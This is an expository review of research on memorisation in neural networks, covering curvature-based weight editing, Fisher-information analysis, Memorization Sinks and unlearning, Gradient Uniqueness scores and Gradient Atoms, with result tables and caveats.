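Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B. They tested the edited model on passages from its training data, prompting it with 64 tokens and requiring the next 48 to match exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of famous quotations. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which parameters to remove, and with a simpler edit that removes the smallest components of the weight matrices without using any data.

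| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages reproduced | Quotations reproduced | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

None of the methods used the quotations for training or tuning, so the second column is the better test of whether an edit reduces memorisation in general. The curvature edit did far better than BalancedSubnet, but hardly better than the edit that used no data. The difference between those two edits was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters, which reproduced 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the edit that used no data. The curvature edit still needed some labels, because the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

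Some of the memorised text also survived. After the edit, the model still got at least three-quarters of the tokens right in 23.8% of the quotations. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt within a passage, the average length of exact recall rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and expect that further training could bring them back.

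The results were better in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Before the edit, the network gave 81.6% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. After the edit, it did so for only 3.5% and gave 66.5% their true labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The same kind of network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

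### Damage to arithmetic and facts

The edited language model kept almost all of its ability to reason from information in the prompt but lost much of its ability to calculate or to recall facts without help.

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, with the source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
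| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

In one word problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, were almost unaffected, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. One would expect this difference if a fact's curvature depends on how much of the data uses it.

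The removals are interventions, so they show that recitation, arithmetic and the recall of rare facts all depend on the removed directions. They don't show that the model does arithmetic by memorising sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that a little-used direction could instead contain a precise and sophisticated mechanism. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from their employer, Goodfire, describes the method as "not yet mature" and sometimes heavy-handed. The edit is also far broader than Eichin and colleagues' edit to Pythia, which targeted known passages.

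### Which data determine the curvature?

How well memorised content can be separated from general content also depends on the layer and on the data used to measure curvature. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated the exact Fisher information for each layer instead of using the K-FAC approximation. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data. When they kept only the 45 strongest directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but recalled the labels of fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the memorised labels from the ability to classify photographs.

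In a second experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels and edited all the layers together. The strongest directions favoured the true labels when they measured curvature using only correctly labelled images. When they used a sample of the full training set, this separation broke down, although some individual layers still showed it. This is a practical problem because anyone trying to remove the effects of wrong labels usually doesn't know which labels are wrong.

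The idea of private directions also fits the noise images better than the mislabelled photographs. In the first layer, noise images contributed mainly to the low-curvature directions, while mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportions at every level of curvature. But even the noise images were not fully separate from one another, since removing the nine strongest directions for a single noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set from 100% to 75.6%. Bernstein and colleagues therefore distinguish this kind of editing from unlearning, which requires removing chosen examples and leaving the others intact.

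Other researchers keep the low-curvature directions and change a model only along them, to disturb its existing abilities as little as possible. *CrispEdit* (2026) does this to edit a model's knowledge, and *CurvDelta* (2026) does it both to teach a model something new and to make it unlearn something.

### Why separating the gradients failed

Another approach is to decide, before training begins, where a network will store memorised text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried dividing the neurons in each feed-forward layer into two groups. Repeated sequences could update only the "memorisation" neurons, and all other text could update only the "general" neurons. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories seen once and 100 stories repeated 128 times.

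This failed in two ways. The repeated stories were useful examples of English, but the general neurons learned nothing from them, so the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Deleting the memorisation neurons then made its predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training continued.

The second failure occurred because the method separated the updates but not the outputs. Suppose the memorisation neurons add 0.4 to the output on ordinary text with a target of 1. Training on that text can change only the general neurons, which learn to supply the remaining 0.6. Deleting the memorisation neurons then lowers the output to 0.6, even though ordinary text never updated them. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and prove a lower bound on the resulting error in a simplified network. The bound in their appendix is proportional to N(1 − η)^N after N further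 steps, which peaks near N = 1/η and then falls towards zero, so the evidence that the damage grows throughout training comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

### Memorization Sinks

Memorization Sinks lets every sequence update a set of shared neurons, which made up 70% of each feed-forward layer in the main experiment. The remaining neurons form a pool of "sinks". Each sequence has an identifier that determines which 30% of the sinks are switched on when the model trains on it. Copies of a sequence have the same identifier, so they always use the same sinks.

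The method relies on the interference between examples. Ghosal and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a repeated sequence has a next token that never follows the other sequences. Each step on another sequence lowers the score of that token by at least

η × (the token's predicted probability there) × (the activation term between the two sequences)

This is the last layer's part of the cross-example effect. If the repeated sequence appears every 40 steps, this interference affects the shared neurons on all 39 steps between copies but each sink on only about 12, so the sinks retain more of what they learn. Once the sinks have fitted the sequence, its errors are small and it no longer changes the shared neurons much, while other text continues to erode what those neurons had memorised. Co-adaptation is also weaker, because the shared neurons can't depend on sinks that are usually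 off.

After training, the researchers deleted all the sinks. The model then predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was almost zero. With the sinks deleted, the loss on these stories rose to about 66% of what it was for a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

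The method still worked when up to 10% of the repeated copies had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. It also failed when 70% of the pool was active for each sequence, as expected if the sinks retain the text because they are protected from interference. These experiments compare complete training runs that differ in how the neurons are used, so they are strong evidence that the design causes the separation.

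Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, assigned the sinks to sources instead of individual sequences. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, with 100 of 8,000 sinks active for each article in every feed-forward layer. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks per layer on average. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article. The model then lost the facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. This closely matched the behaviour of a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

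In a separate model trained partly on the Harry Potter books, switching off the books' sinks left the model relearning the text no faster than one that had never seen it, whereas ten steps of further training reversed a standard unlearning method. Most editing methods have not been compared with a model trained without the text. However, this method can remove only sources defined before training, and switching off a sink does not delete its weights. Deleting them would slightly affect other articles, because about 75,000 articles use each sink.

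### Gradient Uniqueness

A developer may also want to know which examples a model is likely to disclose. Gradient Uniqueness, the score that Abdelghafar and colleagues calculate with the ghost method, is meant to show this. For example j, it is

g_jᵀ (Σ_{k≠j} g_k g_kᵀ + cI)⁻¹ g_j

where c is a small positive constant. The matrix in brackets is a sum of the same kind that K-FAC approximates, but without example j and with the actual labels. Inverting it gives the most weight to directions that the other examples rarely use. If g_j has a squared length of 4 and c = 0.1, the score is 4/0.1 = 40 when g_j is orthogonal to all the other gradients. If one other example has the same gradient and the rest are orthogonal, the score falls to 4/4.1 = 0.98.

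The matrix has a row for every parameter, but computing the score takes only the batch's table of gradient dot products. If K is this table and h_j is the jth diagonal entry of K(K + cI)⁻¹, the score is exactly h_j/(1 − h_j). Abdelghafar and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the final parameters reveal about whether an example was in the training set. This limit rises with the example's total score over training, assuming batch gradients are roughly normally distributed.

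To test the score, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd statements, such as a claim that spaghetti grows in underwater caves. They then gave the model the first 12 tokens of selected sentences and counted how many it completed exactly.

| How they chose the sentences | Completed, of 20 | Completed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Gradient Uniqueness | 20 | 35 |
| Highest effect of inclusion, from repeated training runs | 7 | 19 |
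| At random (two trials) | 5 and 9 | – |

The 20 highest-scoring sentences were all absurd statements, which had high loss and which the model was generally more likely to reproduce. Comparing the score with loss or gradient length alone would show how much the other examples' gradients add. In another test, on news articles, the model reproduced 70% of the highest-scoring group but nearly 90% of the next group.

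These results are correlations, because the researchers didn't change an example's uniqueness and measure whether the model then memorised it more or less. A low score also doesn't mean that a passage can't be extracted. A software licence with many copies may have a low score because removing one copy changes little, yet the model may reproduce it perfectly. Abdelghafar and colleagues make the same point about common knowledge.

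### Gradient Atoms

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) looks for gradient directions that many documents share, instead of directions that set one document apart. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instructions and responses, and calculated each document's gradient over the 2.2 million trainable parameters. A refinement of K-FAC supplied 50 high-curvature directions for each of 136 sets of weights. Rosser expressed each gradient in these directions, divided each component by the square root of its curvature so that the sharpest directions did not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. An algorithm then approximated each gradient as a combination of a few "atoms" from a set of 500.

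An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. These five corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The atoms grouped documents by type of task rather than by subject, but these groupings are only correlations.

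Rosser also added five of the atoms to the model's weights, or subtracted them, at different strengths. The table gives the largest effects on how often each behaviour occurred.

| Atom | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
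| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is good evidence that this atom affects the behaviour. The falls are weaker evidence, because a large enough change can stop a behaviour by damaging the model, and the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths. Rosser states that all five atoms suppressed their behaviour almost completely, but code still appeared in 28% of responses. An atom's coherence was also a poor predictor of the size of its effect, which was largest for one of the least coherent atoms.

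The interventions show that some of these weight directions control behaviour, but they do not show that the documents associated with an atom taught the model that behaviour. Testing that would require retraining without those documents. The method is also poorly suited to finding memorised passages, because it keeps only the directions with the highest curvature and discards the lower-curvature ones, where Merullo and colleagues found most of the memorised text.
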